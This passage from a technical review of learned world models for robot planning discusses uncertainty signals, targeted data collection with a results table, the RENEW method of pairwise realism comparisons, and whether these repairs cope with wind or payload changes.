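$$u_r = \bigl\lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \bigr\rVert$$

The other signals measure how much the prediction changes during the model's internal refinement steps and how much it varies with the random starting noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because predictions for fast scenes would otherwise always look unreliable. On about 9,000 held-out recorded sequences, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. But Tian and colleagues found that scores of this kind did little better than chance on plans that a planner had selected.

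Hansen and Wang use the signals to collect data, where this weakness matters less. Their planner searches for the actions with the highest warning signal and executes them. If the search exploits the signal and finds a false alarm, it wastes only one run. Errors that trigger no warning remain uncorrected.

They collected 50 runs for each of the ten unseen tasks and for ten familiar ones, fine-tuned the model, and planned with CEM. The middle column shows how much better the model's predictions are than repeating the last image, in decibels, with negative numbers meaning they are worse. The planning scores, from 0 to 1, are averages of three episodes per unseen task.

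| New data | Prediction quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Targeted data came fairly close to expert and human data, which are harder to obtain. Each score comes from only 30 episodes, so the order of the best rows isn't certain. The first three rows show that adding data from doing nothing or from random actions greatly improved the predictions but made planning worse. Perhaps those runs seldom earned any reward, so the model learned too little about what success looks like.

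Hansen and Wang also tried a repair that needs no new data. They changed the training so that it drew equally from every task, instead of mostly from tasks with long recordings. This improved predictions on held-out recordings slightly, by 0.9 decibels.

### Asking which prediction looks more realistic

When new runs are too dangerous, people may still be able to recognise a wrong prediction. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains a model on comparisons between pairs of predicted transitions. The labeller is supposed to choose the more realistic transition, not the one that does better at the task. In a maze, for example, a predicted path through a wall may reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A labeller who rewarded success could choose that path and make exploitation of the model worse.

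For two predicted sequences σ⁰ and σ¹, the method computes the log-probability ℓ that the model assigns to each and treats the labeller's choice as

$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a realistic move and 0.6 to a jump through the wall, this formula gives a 25% chance that the labeller prefers the realistic move. When the labeller prefers it, training raises the realistic move's probability relative to that of the jump.

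Each comparison carries little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match or improve on one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a pretrained model and collects comparisons in states where an ensemble's predictions differ. In a 10×10 maze, 1,600 of these comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons in randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On the puzzle game Sokoban, with more comparisons, RENEW improved the pretrained model, whereas choosing states at random made it worse.

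The labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics, so these experiments don't show how well people would do. People would easily notice a jump through a wall, but they couldn't judge whether a gust should tip a drone by 15 or 20 degrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy, not whether an agent then planned better. A planner needs only one gap in a wall, so a maze model that is 97% correct could still be exploitable. And if the networks all predict the same gap, RENEW is unlikely to select it for labeling.

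### What these repairs do about wind

All these experiments tested repairs for errors in a model of a fixed environment. None changed the robot's mass or added disturbances after training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* suggests that adversarial training may also help against disturbances, but does not test this. The closest evidence is from the ROMBRL experiments, in which noise lowered the score of MOBILE, another method that penalises uncertain predictions.

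MOPO's proof can cover wind, because its bound holds for any dynamics within u of the model. If the model's error in calm air is at most u, and wind shifts at most a fraction η of the probability at each step, a penalty of λ(u + η) gives a lower bound on the score in every such wind. With γ = 0.99, though, an η of 0.01 again adds 0.99 to the penalty at each step. The engineer could limit the penalty by making η large only where wind matters, such as along an exposed ridge, but would need to know where those places are.

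The round-trip check can't detect a change that occurs only after training. If a drone picks up a heavy payload, the model still predicts the movement of a light drone, and the reverse network correctly reads the planned actions back from that prediction, so the mismatch stays near zero. A mismatch could appear if the network instead read the actions from states observed during flight, because the heavy drone would climb less than its thrust implies. Tian and colleagues apply the check only to predictions.

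New data can cover disturbances if the robot encounters them while collecting it. For example, an engineer could run online world modelling in a simulator with gusts, so that the model learns both from plans that fail in wind and from plans that exploit the model's errors. LiRA did something similar with pushes on a real four-legged robot, but had no comparison robot to show how much the pushes helped.
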